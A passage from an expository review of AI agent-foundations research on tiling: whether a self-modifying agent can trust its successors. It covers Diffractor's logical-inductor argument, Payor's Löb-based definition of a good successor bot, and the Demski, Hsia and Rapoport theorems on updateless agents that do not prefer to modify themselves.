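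The argument fails if the agent explores, meaning that it sometimes takes random actions to learn what they do. A successor that explores does not always choose the best action, so one that never explores may look better. But without exploration, some actions have probability zero, and "the expected utility if I take this action" is then undefined or arbitrary. An agent might believe that it would take a certain action only after a malfunction, therefore avoid the action, and never discover that it was harmless. Diffractor also pointed out that the proof needs exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. Diffractor did not know how the agent would behave in the procrastination paradox.

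Commenters focused on the fourth assumption. One observed that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its theory cannot prove or refute, so the assumption cannot hold for every condition. Diffractor answered that the proof needs it only for statements about the agent's next action, which the agent will know by the time it makes the later estimate. The commenter replied that the statement must then be settled by that step, not just eventually, and Diffractor agreed. In a later comment, Diffractor reported being less confident that the assumption holds for all conditions.

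### Proving that a proof will exist

James Payor returned to agents that act on proofs in *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025). His first bot, which took the chocolate and admitted any successor it could prove good, failed to prove itself good. Payor repaired it by changing the definition of "good":

**A bot is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good.**

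The definition refers to itself only inside "provably", so the diagonal lemma lets us construct it. The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when it finds a proof that the successor is good in this sense. Every successor it accepts is therefore provably good, and showing this requires no instance of the soundness schema. The bot can prove itself good and accept a copy of itself. It also accepts Payor's first bot and every successor that bot would have accepted.

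The designer wants every bot in the chain to take the chocolate, but the bot proves something weaker. To conclude that every bot takes it, the designer has to assume that the theory is sound. The first successor is provably good, so by soundness it is good. It therefore takes the chocolate and accepts only provably good successors, and the same argument applies to each later bot. The bot cannot carry out this argument in its own theory. Payor's result resembles Rogers's proposal in that the belief in soundness stays outside the logic, but Payor says exactly how the bot decides.

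The method would be unsafe for a goal that an agent can put off. Suppose a bot counted as good if it pressed a button or accepted a provably good successor. For a bot that never presses the button and accepts only copies of itself, "this bot is good" would be equivalent to "this bot is provably good". This is a Henkin sentence, so it is provable by Löb's theorem. The bot would pass the test, although no bot in its chain ever presses the button. The chocolate goal avoids this because every bot has to take the chocolate itself.

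Payor calls the solution brittle. For example, his bot rejects a successor that accepts others after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists. To approve that successor, the bot would have to infer "provable" from "provably provable", which is again an instance of the soundness schema. Another commenter worried that the self-referential definition might have many solutions, and that bots built on different ones would not trust each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

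Another suggestion in the comments was that an agent could accept successors that are very likely to be good, provided the chance of failure shrinks fast enough from one generation to the next to keep the total risk small. Payor asked what would justify trusting the probabilities.

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define trust without mentioning proofs. An agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self when given the opportunity. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches.

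The theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks for $10, and on tails it pays $100, but only to agents that would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, most agents would keep their $10, so before the toss they would want to modify themselves into agents that pay. A UDT agent would pay without being modified, so it doesn't need to modify itself.

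A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can choose the same behaviour directly. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has already chosen every response does not need to trust its later self. A realistic agent cannot work out all its future choices in advance.

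UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red too. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself. A second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that each part of a better overall plan also looks better on its own, which comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

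The main theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It makes five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modification changes the response to one other observation and cannot force further self-modifications. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying itself is worth the same as pretending to and then giving the new response anyway. |
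| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the later response comes from the best pair of responses, the agent expects at least that pair's value, even without knowing the response. |
| Action Coordination | The later response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0. |

Fairness implies that a self-modification is worth the same as some pair of ordinary responses, and so no more than the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least the value of the best pair if its later response is the one from that pair. By Action Coordination, that response is the one UDT 1.0 will choose, and the agent already knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0. So some ordinary action is at least as good as the self-modification.

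Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification severe, though they expect a better proof could loosen them. They also consider Faith in Joint Argmax a rather strong assumption, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The agent also needs probabilities about its own expectations. They point to Christiano's framework for these, but it isn't computationally feasible.

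*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later work, allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by up to ε. This error does not grow during the proof, so the agent prefers a self-modification to its best ordinary action by at most ε. The agent learns from repeated decisions, and its average error tends to zero. One version of the result assumes that the probability of each response does not depend on the response in the other situation. Another drops this assumption but guarantees the result only within a restricted set of arrangements, which may not include the best one.

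A third version requires the agent to try every pair of ordinary responses infinitely often, but in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. Exploration broke Diffractor's proof, which required the successor to choose the best action every time, but it does no harm here because the theorem concerns only the average over all rounds. The agent never has to try an irreversible self-modification, since by fairness some ordinary pair of responses has the same value.

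A guarantee about the average permits exceptions. If the agent strongly preferred to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the average preference would still tend to zero, but the agent might make a harmful change in just one of those rounds. The work also keeps Limited Self-Modification and assumes that the modified agent uses the same evolving set of probabilities. A successor that learns its own probabilities, as a newly built machine might, would need a different proof.
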